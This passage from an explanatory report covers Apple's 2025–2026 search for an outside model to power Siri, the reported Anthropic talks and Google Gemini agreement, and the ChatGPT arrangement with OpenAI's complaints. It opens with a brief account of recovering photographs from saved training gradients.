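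The saved data was a gradient, the set of adjustments that training on the photograph would make to a neural network. In the simple network they used, the adjustment to each of a neuron's weights equals one pixel value multiplied by a number *b*, which is the adjustment to another parameter of that neuron:

saved adjustment = *b* × pixel value

Dividing by *b* gives back the pixel. The researchers recovered a 64-by-64-pixel version of each photograph almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes. Recovery is usually harder with larger networks or gradients that combine many pictures.

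Husain and Nguyen did not test Apple's servers and do not claim that Apple trains on users' photographs. Their simulated device accepted any software in the log, even if nobody had examined it. On the real system, a researcher could download the dishonest program and might find the code that saves the data. Husain and Nguyen recommend blocking storage and outgoing connections for tasks that do not need them, and having independent reviewers check what the software is allowed to do.

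## Apple's search for an outside model in 2025

In early 2025 Apple still planned to run the new Siri on its own models, but by November it was close to paying Google for one. Apple said almost nothing about the search at the time, and most of the public account comes from Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, who relied on unnamed sources. Dozens of outlets repeated his reports, but repetition is not independent confirmation. The Information and the Financial Times did their own reporting on parts of the story.

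According to 9to5Mac's *New report details Apple’s AI shakeup*, Gurman traces the change of course to a meeting of executives in early 2025. The personalized Siri was about to be delayed, and the executives met to agree on a recommendation for Tim Cook, who was not there. Mike Rockwell volunteered to fix the assistant. Gurman (2025) reports in *Apple Eyes Major Shift to Siri to Revitalize Its AI Efforts* that after taking over Siri in March, Rockwell told his new group to test whether it handled requests better with Apple's models or with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini.

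### Why Apple doubted its own models

Craig Federighi had concluded that Apple's models did not perform well enough on its devices, according to a report by The Information summarized in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026). Members of the team that built the models thought they were being blamed for someone else's work. They said part of the problem was optimization (making a model run quickly within a device's limited memory), which was the job of Federighi's own software organization. Some also complained that nobody had told them clearly how Apple would use their models. The second complaint is weaker, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not designed their models around Apple's products either.

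On servers, Apple's models were also much smaller than the one it later arranged to get from Google:

| Model | Parameters | Memory needed at 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model in 2025 | about 3 billion | 1.5 gigabytes |
| Apple's server model in 2025 | 150 billion | 75 gigabytes |
| Server model Apple was developing | 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes |
| Custom Gemini model for Apple | 1.2 trillion | 600 gigabytes |

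Apple published the first parameter count, and the other three come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. By these figures, the Gemini model had eight times as many parameters as the one on Apple's servers. Size is only a rough guide to quality, and many large models use a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text. Still, Dittmar and colleagues later measured a clear gap in general knowledge between Apple's server model and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, although that version was newer than the ones Apple tested in mid-2025.

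Apple was also losing people who might have closed the gap. On July 7, 2025, *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree* (Gurman, 2025) reported that Ruoming Pang, the head of the models team, was leaving for Meta, which had offered a package worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Tom Gunter, one of Pang's top deputies, had left the month before. The Financial Times counted about a dozen AI staff lost to rivals since January, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Real AI Crisis Isn't Siri* (2025). In early September, Storyboard18's *Apple’s four senior AI researchers quit, defect to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reported four more departures.

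Gurman put the models team at roughly 100 people, while the Financial Times put its core at 50 to 60. If the first dozen people to leave all came from that team, it lost between an eighth and a quarter of its members in seven months.

Rockwell ordered the tests months before Pang and Gunter left, so the best-known departures cannot explain why Apple started looking outside. The search may instead have encouraged people to leave. Gurman reported that the talks with outside companies had hurt morale on the team and that some members had told colleagues they might leave. But many of them would have had good reason to leave anyway, because Meta was offering some engineers between $10 million and $40 million a year, and Apple often paid its AI engineers half the market rate or less.

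### The argument over buying a model

Federighi and Rockwell saw no need to depend on models they considered inferior when Apple could use a partner's. Other device makers already used partners' models. Samsung ran many of its Galaxy AI features on Gemini, and Amazon used Claude in Alexa+, the new version of its voice assistant.

Cost was another reason to use an outside model. People who had worked closely with Federighi told The Information that he was careful with money and wary of investments with uncertain returns. Google, Meta and OpenAI were spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers, chips and researchers. Apple was betting that computing and talent would get cheaper and that devices would eventually handle most everyday requests. If it was right, licensing a model for a few years would cost far less than trying to compete with those companies.

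John Giannandrea, who still ran AI research, favored building large language models in-house. The executives who wanted to buy models from outside disagreed with him mainly about the next few years. They believed Apple should own its models once they were good enough, because future products such as a tabletop robot and smart glasses would depend heavily on them. Relying on a supplier would also expose Apple to a possible price increase when the contract ended.

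Engineers on the models team feared that Siri would be only the first feature to move to an outside model. Apple was not working on replacing its on-device models at the time, and in 2024 it had turned down an offer from OpenAI to train some. But around the end of May 2025, Apple had dropped Swift Assist, a programming assistant it was building on its own models, and decided to let developers use ChatGPT or Claude in its programming software instead.

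Apple kept both options open for months. It had approved a budget of several billion dollars for running its own models in the cloud in 2026, and its engineers continued building a Siri that used them. Engadget's *Apple is reportedly considering using Gemini to power the new Siri* cites an August Bloomberg report that Apple was developing two versions of the assistant, Linwood with its own models and Glenwood with outside technology. Apple also considered buying the AI search company Perplexity and held brief talks with Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

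### Anthropic and OpenAI

Bloomberg's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* made the search public on June 30, 2025. Apple had talked to Anthropic and OpenAI and asked both to train versions of their models that Apple could test on its own cloud servers.

Apple wanted the supplier's model to run on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. This was unusual because AI companies normally keep their models in data centers they own or rent and let customers send queries to them. The supplier would have to adapt its model to Apple's chips and put a copy of the parameters on Apple's machines. This is a serious risk for an AI company because anyone who obtains the parameters can run the model without its maker. Apple had already tested whether the arrangement was technically feasible.

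After several rounds of tests, Rockwell and other executives judged Anthropic's technology the most promising for Siri. Adrian Perica, Apple's head of corporate development, then opened negotiations with Anthropic. Gurman did not describe the tests, so it is unclear what Claude did better than the other models.

The negotiations faltered over Anthropic's asking price of several billion dollars a year, which would rise sharply each year, and Apple began to consider OpenAI and other suppliers. In a clip quoted in MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026), Gurman told the technology show TBPN in January 2026 that Apple was "going to rebuild Siri around Claude". In a longer quotation in Stuff, he said the price would have doubled every year for the next three years.

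APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*, which reproduces a CNET article, gives a lower figure, citing another Bloomberg report that Anthropic would have cost $1.5 billion a year. The two accounts would be consistent if $1.5 billion was only the first year's fee. Doubling it twice gives $3 billion and then $6 billion, for a total of $10.5 billion over three years. But this is a guess, and the lower figure could equally come from a different stage of the talks.

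Much less has been reported about OpenAI. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to become Apple's model supplier. If so, OpenAI may have withdrawn before Apple could reject it. By late August, only Anthropic and Google were still candidates, according to iDrop News' *Apple Reportedly Enlisting Google Gemini to Supercharge Siri*.

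### Two sets of talks with Google

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had publicly discussed a possible agreement with Apple before any of these reports appeared. On April 30, 2025, he testified in Washington at a trial over how to restore competition in online search. When a government lawyer asked about Apple, Pichai said Google hoped to reach an agreement by mid-2025 to include Gemini in Apple Intelligence (Godoy, 2025, *Google hopes to reach Gemini deal with Apple this year*). The companies had no agreement yet, but Pichai had discussed the idea with Cook in 2024.

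Pichai's sworn testimony is much firmer evidence than the anonymous accounts, but he was probably describing a different product. Siri could already pass a question to ChatGPT if the user agreed, and observers expected Gemini to become a second such option, according to heise's *Deal this year*. Bloomberg later reported that talks about adding Gemini to Siri as a chatbot nearly succeeded in 2024 and again in early 2025 but produced no feature. Bloomberg described these talks as separate from the negotiations over a model to run Siri itself.

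Those negotiations became public on August 22, 2025. Bloomberg's *Apple Explores Using Google Gemini AI to Power Revamped Siri* (2025) reported that Apple had recently approached Google about a custom model to serve as the basis of the new Siri, and that Google had begun training one that could run on Apple's servers. 9to5Mac's *Apple considers Google Gemini to power next-gen Siri, internal AI ‘bake-off’ underway* (2025) called the contest a "bake-off". Gemini had been among the models Rockwell told his group to assess in the spring, before Apple asked Google for a custom version.

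### The near-final deal of November 2025

At the start of November, Gurman told a reader in a newsletter that Apple had concluded that Anthropic offered the better model, but that Google "made more sense financially", partly because Apple and Google already had a search relationship. Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025) quotes his answer.

On November 5, Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported that the companies were finalizing an agreement under which Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Bloomberg attributed both figures to people with knowledge of the matter, and the companies have not confirmed either one. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) noted that the companies did not disclose the terms when they announced their collaboration in January 2026.

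Infinity Compliance's *Apple, Google close in on $1-billion/year AI deal* reproduces the full text of the November report, which says Google's model would provide Siri's planner and summarizer. The planner works out which steps a request needs and in what order, and the summarizer turns the material that comes back into an answer. Apple's own models would continue to run some other features. Apple would have given Google's model the parts of the job that need the most general ability and those where a mistake does the most damage.

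Apple intended the arrangement to be temporary. Its models team was working on the server model with 1 trillion parameters and hoped to have it ready for consumer products as early as 2026. Apple's executives believed it could come close to the custom Gemini in quality. But by then the team had lost its leader and many of its researchers, and Google was still improving Gemini.

The agreement also did not give Apple a model for China, where the government has long blocked Google's services. Apple planned to use its own models there, with a filter from the Chinese company Alibaba to adjust content as the government required.

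Some of the reported plans changed. Bloomberg thought the companies were unlikely to promote the partnership publicly, but they announced it about two months later. Bloomberg also reported that the Gemini model would run on Apple's own Private Cloud Compute servers, but the largest of the models that Apple presented in June 2026 runs in Google's cloud. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the 1.2-trillion-parameter model was called Apple Foundation Models Version 10 internally, and a more capable Version 11 might run on Google's servers. Bloomberg had warned that the plans could still change, so these differences do not show that its sources were wrong. The 1.2 trillion figure therefore describes a model planned in 2025, not necessarily one that Apple released.

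### Why Apple chose Google

The only reason Apple has given publicly is in its joint statement with Google of January 12, 2026, which said Apple had decided "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology provided "the most capable foundation" for its own models. A joint announcement with a new supplier is unlikely to include a frank comparison, since Apple would hardly have said there that it preferred another company's model but found it too expensive. Daring Fireball (2026) noted the same day that the wording was also an admission that the Apple Foundation Models had not really had a foundation before, if they needed one from Google.

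The statement and Gurman's report that Anthropic had the better model could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Apple tested the models only for running Siri, while the statement concerns a foundation for a whole set of Apple models. The range of the Gemini family suited that broader purpose, whereas Anthropic specialized in large models for text and code. The Information reported that Apple planned to shrink and adapt its partner's models to run on its own hardware. A supplier that allowed this would have been more useful to Apple than one that offered only a slightly better assistant. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have allowed it.

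Google also improved its models during the year, releasing Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November 2025. The release may have made it easier for Apple to say two months later that Google's technology was the most capable. It probably had little to do with Apple's original choice, because the agreement was nearly complete by mid-November.

The difference in quality between the models may have been too small to matter much. Gruber (2025) compared the decision to choosing between a Mercedes and a BMW when the BMW dealer offers a much better price. From everyday use of the companies' apps, he thought Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were close to one another and Siri was at least two generations behind all of them. These were one user's impressions, and small differences can matter more when a model has to carry out actions than when it answers questions. But either supplier offered a large improvement over the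 existing Siri.

Price is the best-supported unofficial explanation, although it rests on unnamed sources, even in Gurman's on-the-record comments on TBPN. Gurman reported the dispute over Anthropic's fee in June 2025, before Google had emerged as the likely supplier, so the explanation was not invented after the fact. At $1 billion a year, Google's models would cost Apple $3 billion over three years. Anthropic would have charged $10.5 billion over the same period, even at the lower starting price, if its fee doubled each year.

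Apple's search agreement with Google seems to have first hurt and later helped Google's chances of supplying the model. Apple first gave priority to Anthropic and OpenAI because the agreement's future was uncertain, according to TechNews' *蘋果產品開發高度仰賴 Anthropic 模型,Siri 合作曾列首選* (2026). The US Justice Department was then asking a court to ban Google's payments to Apple. In September 2025 the judge allowed the payments to continue but barred exclusive contracts. Apple had already approached Google by August, so the ruling did not start the talks, though it may have made the agreement on the models easier to finish. Gurman's anonymous sources did not explain exactly how the existing relationship made Google a better financial choice.

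Google's ability to serve Apple's customers at scale is a plausible reason for Apple's choice, but the evidence is indirect. Google has its own data centers and designs its own AI chips, while Anthropic rented much of its computing power from other companies, including Google. This difference would have mattered little under the November plan, because Apple expected to run the model itself. It mattered more once Apple considered putting a larger model on Google's servers. The January statement mentions Google's "cloud technology" alongside the Gemini models.

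Apple's demand to control where the model ran probably did not decide its choice between Google and Anthropic. Google had begun training a model for Apple's servers by August. Anthropic was apparently willing to make a similar arrangement for Apple's staff. 9to5Mac's *New interview highlights Apple’s dependence on Anthropic for product development* quotes Gurman as saying that Apple ran custom versions of Claude on its own internal servers. Serving hundreds of millions of iPhone owners is a much larger job than supplying tools to employees, but the reported dispute with Anthropic was over the fee.

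## The January 2026 agreement and its terms

Apple and Google have not published the contract behind their January 2026 agreement. The public record consists of a four-sentence joint statement, later remarks by executives, and press reports citing unnamed sources on the price and Apple's rights.

The companies announced the agreement quietly. Apple gave CNBC a short version of their joint statement and declined to comment on the terms, while Google posted the joint statement on X and its own website, according to Daring Fireball's *Apple, Rather Quietly and With No Details, Announces Partnership With Google*. Google referred CNBC to the joint statement.

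### The joint statement clause by clause

The companies announced "a multi-year collaboration". That implies at least two years, but they gave no start date, end date or conditions for renewal. "Collaboration" is also less specific than "license" or "purchase", and does not indicate who pays whom.

Under the agreement, "the next generation of Apple Foundation Models" would be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. Taken literally, that phrase covers a single generation. Apple introduced its first models in June 2024 and its third generation, AFM 3, in June 2026, so a multi-year contract will probably outlast AFM 3. The companies did not say whether Apple's later models would also build on Gemini.

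"Based on" could mean that Apple would adjust a Gemini model, start from Gemini's parameters and continue training, or train a separate model on Gemini's outputs. The companies did not specify which until June, when Apple partly explained it in presenting AFM 3. "Cloud technology" could likewise mean servers for training the models, servers for answering users' requests, or both.

The companies then said Apple's models would "help power future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personalized Siri coming this year". They did not say that Gemini itself would answer Siri's users, and "help power" does not rule out the use of other models. Siri was the only feature they named, and they gave no date more specific than 2026. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* relayed reports that a first Siri update would come in the spring, as part of iOS 26.4. Apple released Siri AI in September,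 later than those reports predicted but within the year the companies had given.

The next sentence, about Apple's "careful evaluation" of Google's technology, gives a reason for the choice and contains no commitment.

In the last sentence of their statement, the companies said that Apple Intelligence would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute" (PCC). PCC is a system, and the companies did not say who would own the servers it ran on. At the time it ran only on Apple's own servers, and many readers assumed that it would stay there. 9to5Mac, for instance, wrote that the Gemini models would run on Apple's own PCC servers. Five months later, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers for its largest model, without contradicting the statement.

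The same sentence ends with a promise to maintain "Apple's industry-leading privacy standards". AppleInsider (2026) compared this to Siri's existing link to ChatGPT, under which OpenAI may not train on users' data. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* likewise described the agreement as not requiring data sharing. Both readings are plausible, given how Apple designed PCC. But the companies did not say what data Google might receive, and Apple sets its own privacy standards. Users' protection therefore depends on how PCC works and on any data clauses in the unpublished contract.

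### How investors reacted

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose about 1 percent on the day. Reuters' *Alphabet Becomes 4th Member of $4-Trillion Club on AI Success* (2026) reports that they climbed as much as 1.7 percent to a record $334.04 and then gave up the gain. They must have recovered some of it later, because Wealth Professional's *Mag 7 member’s AI win pushes it into US$4 trillion club* gives a closing price of $331.86, and Reuters' figures imply a previous close of about $328.50.

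That made Alphabet the fourth company ever to reach a market value of $4 trillion. Apple was worth about $3.8 trillion. Fortune (2026) reported that Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, called the agreement a "major validation moment for Google". A day later, Kahn and Nolan (2026) wrote in *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* that the deal highlighted Apple's own struggles with AI and could mean trouble for OpenAI.

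Alphabet's 1 percent rise on January 12 added about $40 billion to its market value, 40 times the $1 billion a year that Apple would reportedly pay. The agreement may not have caused the rise, since a 1 percent move is ordinary for a single day and Bloomberg had reported the main points two months earlier. If it did, investors were mostly valuing something other than the fee, such as Apple's endorsement of Gemini. Alphabet's shares had gained about 65 percent in 2025, which contributed far more to its $4 trillion valuation than the January 12 rise.

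### What executives have confirmed since

Apple's executives have said little more about the agreement. On the company's earnings call of January 29, 2026, Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked whether Apple might share in revenue from the partnership, as it does in search. Tim Cook replied that Apple was "not releasing the details", according to the transcript in Snell's *This is Tim* (2026). Another analyst asked whether the agreement changed Apple's plans for its private cloud. Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, also declined to discuss the arrangement and said Apple used a mix of its own and other companies' data center capacity.

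In his one comment that bears on the terms, Cook said Apple would "independently continue to do some of our own stuff", while the personalized Siri would come from the collaboration. The agreement therefore does not stop Apple from developing its own AI, though Cook did not say whether it limits that work.

Google's executives said more about their company's role. On February 4, in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Sundar Pichai told investors that Google was working with Apple "as their preferred Cloud provider and to develop the next generation" of Apple's models. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, used nearly the same words later in the call. The joint statement had mentioned Google's cloud technology but not called Google a preferred provider.

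On that call, Wells Fargo analyst Ken Gawrelski asked how Google would structure its incentives with partners such as Apple, given that it had previously shared search revenue with them. Schindler talked about growth in search and advertising and did not mention Apple.

Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, called the agreement a "monumental partnership" at the company's annual cloud conference in Las Vegas on April 22, 2026. According to 9to5Mac (2026), Kurian said Google was working with Apple as its "preferred cloud provider" to develop Apple's next models, which would be "based on Gemini technology". He added that the personalized Siri would arrive later that year.

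Kurian's sentence differs from Pichai's by one word. Pichai said "and to develop", which makes Google both Apple's cloud supplier and its partner in building the models. Without the "and", Kurian's sentence can mean that Google supplies computing only for developing the models. The omission is weak evidence, but the two readings imply very different costs, because answering requests from hundreds of millions of people takes a great deal of computing. heise online's *Google Cloud* (2026) went further than either executive and reported that Google Cloud would operate the new Siri. That description only partly fits the models Apple presented in June, since only the largest runs in Google's data centers.

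"Preferred" has no fixed meaning, but businesses generally use it for a supplier they turn to first, sometimes at negotiated prices, while still being free to buy from others. Cook and Parekh did not use the phrase on Apple's January or July calls.

According to Snell (2026), in *One last time, this is Tim*, Cook confirmed in July that Siri AI would use "some third-party cloud" as well as Apple's own data centers. Cook did not name Google in that answer or say how the work would be divided. On November 2, Cook's successor, John Ternus, and Parekh told analysts that Apple would charge Siri AI's server costs to its Services business, which also includes iCloud and the App Store. Rijo (2026) noted in *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* that neither said what the servers cost or how much of the work runs on Google's infrastructure.

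### The reported price

Bloomberg's November 2025 figure of about $1 billion a year was for a custom Gemini model that would run on Apple's own PCC servers, according to Engadget's *Apple's Siri AI will be powered by Gemini* (2026). Apple would have provided the machines and electricity under that plan, so the fee would mainly have covered the model and Google's work on adapting it. Apple now also uses Google's data centers, so the $1 billion may leave out a substantial part of what it pays.

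A person familiar with the agreement told the Financial Times that it would take the form of a cloud computing contract and could lead Apple to pay Google several billion dollars over time, according to Pixel Envy's *Google Gemini to Provide Foundation for Some Apple Intelligence Features*. 9to5Mac took this as rough confirmation of Bloomberg's figure of $1 billion a year, which would add up to several billion over three years or more. But the Financial Times gave no period, so its report would fit $2 billion a year equally well. The same article quoted Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, who estimated the contract's value at $5 billion but did not claim to have seen it.

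The form of the contract affects whether the cost rises with use. Under a simple license, a customer might pay a fixed sum however many people use the model. Under a large cloud contract, the customer usually commits to spending a minimum amount on services at agreed rates over several years, and pays more if it exceeds that minimum. Pichai said in February that Google Cloud's existing customers were outpacing their initial commitments by more than 30 percent. If Apple had committed to $1 billion a year and exceeded that by 30 percent, it would pay $1.3 billion that year.

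Even if Apple paid $1 billion a year, it would account for only about 1.4 percent of Google Cloud's sales, which were running at more than $70 billion a year at the start of 2026.

### Reported rights to adapt and distill Gemini

The Information published the most detailed report on Apple's rights in March 2026. It had already reported that Apple could fine-tune Gemini, meaning train it further so that it answers the way Apple wants. The March report added that Apple had "complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities" and could use the model to produce smaller ones through distillation. Gruber quotes the passage, which cites one person with direct knowledge of the arrangement for the claim about smaller models.

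If the report is accurate, Apple has much more access to Gemini than an ordinary customer does. With the model on its own machines, Apple could distill from Gemini's next-word probabilities as well as from its finished answers. It could run the model on as many examples as its servers can handle, including ones chosen to resemble what people ask Siri.

The Decoder adds that Gemini can supply its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering, as training material. A small model trained on this reasoning can learn the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer. AI companies normally try to prevent customers from training models this way, because it lets customers build competing models cheaply. The Decoder notes that Apple is paying to do what Chinese AI companies have allegedly done in secret.

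Google built Gemini for chatbots and business software, and The Information reported that this focus did not always match Apple's plans for Siri. That would give Apple a reason to make its own models from Gemini instead of using Gemini unchanged.

"Complete access" could mean that Apple's engineers can copy and examine Gemini's parameters, or only that they can run the model without restrictions inside a protected system. Google would have good reason to prefer the second, which would keep the parameters under its control. It is also unclear from the phrase which Gemini models Apple can access.

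### Branding and exclusivity

Siri AI carries Apple's name, and Apple reportedly controls the interfaces of the features that use Google's models. In *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*, Joux (2026) calls the arrangement "marque blanche", or white label, meaning that one company makes a product and another sells it under its own brand. The term matches what iPhone owners see, but it is only partly accurate because Apple says publicly that it built its models in collaboration with Google. Kurian's appearance in front of Apple's logo also suggests that Google may advertise the relationship, at least to business customers.

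Neither company has called the agreement exclusive, and their known conduct suggests it is not. Apple kept ChatGPT available in its operating systems and said it would continue some work of its own. Google supplies Gemini to Samsung, Apple's largest rival in phones. The contract could still contain narrower restrictions, such as barring Apple from basing Siri on another company's model for a certain period, or barring Google from selling the custom model to another phone maker. There is no public evidence of either.

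### What $1 billion a year means per device

Apple reported in January 2026 that more than 2.5 billion of its devices were in active use. Dividing the reported fee by that number gives 40 cents per device per year, or about 3 cents a month.

Many of those devices cannot run the new Siri. On the January call, Richard Kramer of Arete Research pointed out that Apple Intelligence had been available only since the iPhone 15 Pro and asked what portion of Apple's devices could use it. Parekh would say only that the number was growing. Any figure for capable devices is therefore an assumption, but the calculation is simple:

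fee per capable device = $0.40 ÷ share of devices that can run the new Siri

| Devices counted | Number | Fee per device per year |
|---|---|---|
| All active devices | 2.5 billion | $0.40 |
| Two in five | 1 billion | $1 |
| One in five | 500 million | $2 |
| One in ten | 250 million | $4 |

The class action over the delayed Siri gives a very cautious minimum for the number of devices that can run Apple Intelligence. It covers about 37 million such phones, all bought in the United States in less than ten months. Divided among those phones alone, $1 billion would come to $27 each. The actual cost per device must be far lower, because the settlement leaves out other countries, later iPhones, and all iPads and Macs.

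The reported fee is small next to the price of an iPhone under any reasonable assumption, and Apple could pay it without raising prices noticeably. The division does not give the full cost of providing Siri AI, because it leaves out Apple's own servers and engineers and any payments to Google for computing beyond the $1 billion. It also does not give the cost of one more user. An extra user adds nothing to the fee if it is fixed, but if Apple pays by usage, someone who asks long questions all day may cost many times the average.

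The number of devices is also a poor measure of the number of customers. A person with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac counts three times, and some owners of capable devices cannot yet use the assistant because of where they live. In July, Cook said Siri AI would initially be unavailable in China, and on iPhones and iPads in the European Union.

The fee comes to roughly a tenth of a cent per Siri request, based on Ternus's statement in November that people make more than 2.5 billion requests a day, or over 900 billion a year. But that count includes simple requests, such as setting a timer, that don't need a large model.

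Outsiders would struggle to find a payment of this size in Apple's accounts. The annual fee works out to $250 million a quarter. Apple's Services business had revenue of $30.7 billion in the quarter that ended in June 2026, so charging the full $250 million to Services would reduce its gross margin by about 0.8 percentage points. That margin fell by 1.1 points during the quarter, which Parekh attributed to a different mix of services.

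### Terms that remain unknown

The length of the agreement is probably the most important missing detail. Apple's executives reportedly saw the arrangement as temporary while the company improved its own models. A short contract would suit that plan but would let Google ask for more money sooner. A longer one would protect Apple from a price increase but could leave it paying for technology it no longer needs.

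The price formula is also unknown. Apple might pay a fixed fee, a fee that rises with use, or a minimum plus extra charges. Apple plans to sell heavy users additional Siri AI capacity through iCloud+, its paid storage subscription, which shows that it expects heavy use to be expensive. But heavy use would be expensive even on Apple's own servers, so the plan is little evidence of what Google charges.

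Nobody outside the companies knows what would happen to Apple's models if the agreement ended. Distilled models run without the larger model they were trained from, so those on people's phones could technically keep working. But the contract might require Apple to stop using them after a certain date, or allow it to keep them but not train new ones from Gemini. Apple would also have to find other servers for the model that runs in Google's data centers. These terms will affect Apple's bargaining position when the contract comes up for renewal, because Apple could more easily walk away if it can keep everything it has made.

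The joint statement does not name a particular version of Gemini. Apple may be entitled to every new generation, may have to pay more for each, or may have rights only to the models available when it signed. Even if the contract gave Apple each new Gemini on the day of its release, Siri could lag behind Google's own products, because Apple would have to retrain its own models, test them and send the smaller ones to users' devices in a software update.

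Neither Apple nor Google had announced a change to the terms by early December 2026. At the end of November, The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* still described Apple's assistant as based on Google's Gemini models.

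## Apple's ChatGPT arrangement and its quarrel with OpenAI

Apple worked with OpenAI on Siri before it turned to Google. In June 2024 it announced that Siri would be able to pass questions to ChatGPT, and it released the feature that December. The arrangement continued after Apple's January 2026 agreement with Google, but by that summer Apple and OpenAI were in court over a separate matter, OpenAI's plans to make hardware.

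### How Siri handed over a question

Apple intended ChatGPT for questions that Siri could not answer well, usually because they called for broad knowledge or a long reply. Its example at the 2024 conference was a cook with salmon, lemons and tomatoes who wanted help planning a five-course meal. When Siri identified a question that ChatGPT could help with, it asked the user for permission before the device sent the question to OpenAI, then displayed the answer in its own window. Users could also ask for ChatGPT by name. Apple added ChatGPT to its writing tools too, where it could draft a text from scratch.

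In its 2024 announcement, Apple said Siri would ask users before sending any question, document or photo to ChatGPT. Users could later turn off the confirmation for ordinary questions. OpenAI received the question and any attachments but not the user's IP address. People could use the feature for free without an OpenAI account, and OpenAI agreed not to store requests made this way. If they connected an account, for example to use features they had paid for, OpenAI's usual data policies applied.

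These protections were weaker than Private Cloud Compute's because an iPhone could not check what software OpenAI's servers were running. Users had to trust OpenAI to keep its promises.

### What each company hoped to gain

Apple needed a capable chatbot quickly. Fortune (2026) wrote that Apple was struggling to deploy strong models of its own at the time and relied on OpenAI's instead. OpenAI wanted access to Apple's customers. Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that Apple was not paying OpenAI, because it considered exposure on its devices at least as valuable as money.

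OpenAI expected to make money from the arrangement through paid ChatGPT subscriptions, which iPhone owners could buy in the Settings app. Apple took a cut. OpenAI initially thought this could bring in billions of dollars a year, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership*. Apple had reportedly encouraged that hope by comparing the opportunity to its search agreement with Google.

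For every $1 billion a year, OpenAI would have needed roughly 6 million subscribers who signed up through Apple. The standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, and OpenAI would get $168 of that if Apple took its usual first-year commission of 30 percent. The ChatGPT feature in Siri was unlikely to attract that many subscribers because it appeared only when Siri could not answer a question and worked without an account.

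### How the Gemini agreement differs

ChatGPT is an outside service. Siri sends it a question, OpenAI's model writes the answer on OpenAI's servers, and the user can see that the answer came from ChatGPT. The Gemini technology is part of Apple's own models, so Siri AI does not ask the user for permission to use it.

Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year, whereas OpenAI had to earn its income from customers it gained through Siri. Apple could also remove ChatGPT without rebuilding Siri, but its own models are based on Gemini, so replacing Gemini would mean training new ones. OpenAI therefore had a much weaker bargaining position than Google.

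When Apple announced the agreement with Google in January 2026, it told CNBC that it was not changing the ChatGPT integration. It did not say how long it would keep the feature.

### OpenAI's complaints in May 2026

On May 14, 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering legal action against Apple over how it had integrated ChatGPT. A person familiar with OpenAI's decision-making confirmed this to the New York Times. The newspaper reported in *OpenAI considers legal action against Apple in strained relationship* (2026) that one option was a notice claiming breach of contract, which OpenAI could send without filing a lawsuit. OpenAI had hired an outside law firm but still hoped to settle out of court.

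OpenAI's main complaint was that too few people found ChatGPT in Siri. It had expected a more prominent place there and a role in more of Apple's apps. Its executives also thought Apple had advertised the feature too little and that answers in Siri's window contained less than those in the ChatGPT app. One unnamed executive told Bloomberg that Apple had not "even made an honest effort". The executive also said that Apple's secrecy had kept OpenAI from knowing exactly how the integration would look, and that Apple had asked it to take "a leap of faith".

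MacRumors also wrote, in its summary of the report, that users had to include the word "ChatGPT" in a request to get an answer from it. *OpenAI may take legal action against Apple over Siri’s ChatGPT integration* (Nusca, 2026) describes an exception. Andrew Nusca, an editor at Fortune, asked Siri that week whether OpenAI had ever sued Apple, and Siri passed the question to ChatGPT on its own. ChatGPT correctly answered that OpenAI had not. Siri may have passed requests to ChatGPT unpredictably, which would also have made it hard for users to learn what the feature could do.

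Low subscription sales would not by themselves put Apple in breach of contract. OpenAI would need a term that required Apple to display or promote ChatGPT in a certain way, and the companies have not published their agreement. If Apple did ask OpenAI for a leap of faith, the contract may have left most decisions about display and promotion to Apple. OpenAI had tried to renegotiate in the preceding months, without success. The New York Times suggested that the threat of legal action could be a bargaining chip, which seems plausible.

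Apple declined to comment, so almost everything public about the dispute comes from OpenAI's side. It is not known whether OpenAI sent the notice.

### Evidence that the deal was never exclusive

OpenAI acknowledged that its agreement with Apple had never been exclusive, according to iClarified (2026), and did not accuse Apple of breaking a promise to use only ChatGPT.

Apple had taken the same position under oath a year earlier, when Eddy Cue, who runs its services business, testified at the Google search trial in Washington in May 2025. According to Bloomberg, Cue said the agreement with OpenAI let Apple add other companies' AI, as well as its own, to its operating systems. He also said Apple had compared ChatGPT with Gemini before choosing OpenAI in 2024, and that Google had proposed terms Apple would not accept.

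Apple repeated the point that September while defending itself against an antitrust suit by Elon Musk's company xAI. Its lawyers told the court it was "widely known" that Apple intended to work with other chatbots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Denies Harming Musk’s xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025). Apple had a legal interest in saying so. OpenAI's later acknowledgment is stronger evidence because it went against OpenAI's own interest.

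ChatGPT was still the only chatbot that Siri could use when xAI sued (MacRumors, *Elon Musk Sues Apple and OpenAI Over Alleged App Store Conspiracy*, 2025). The contract allowed Apple to add others.

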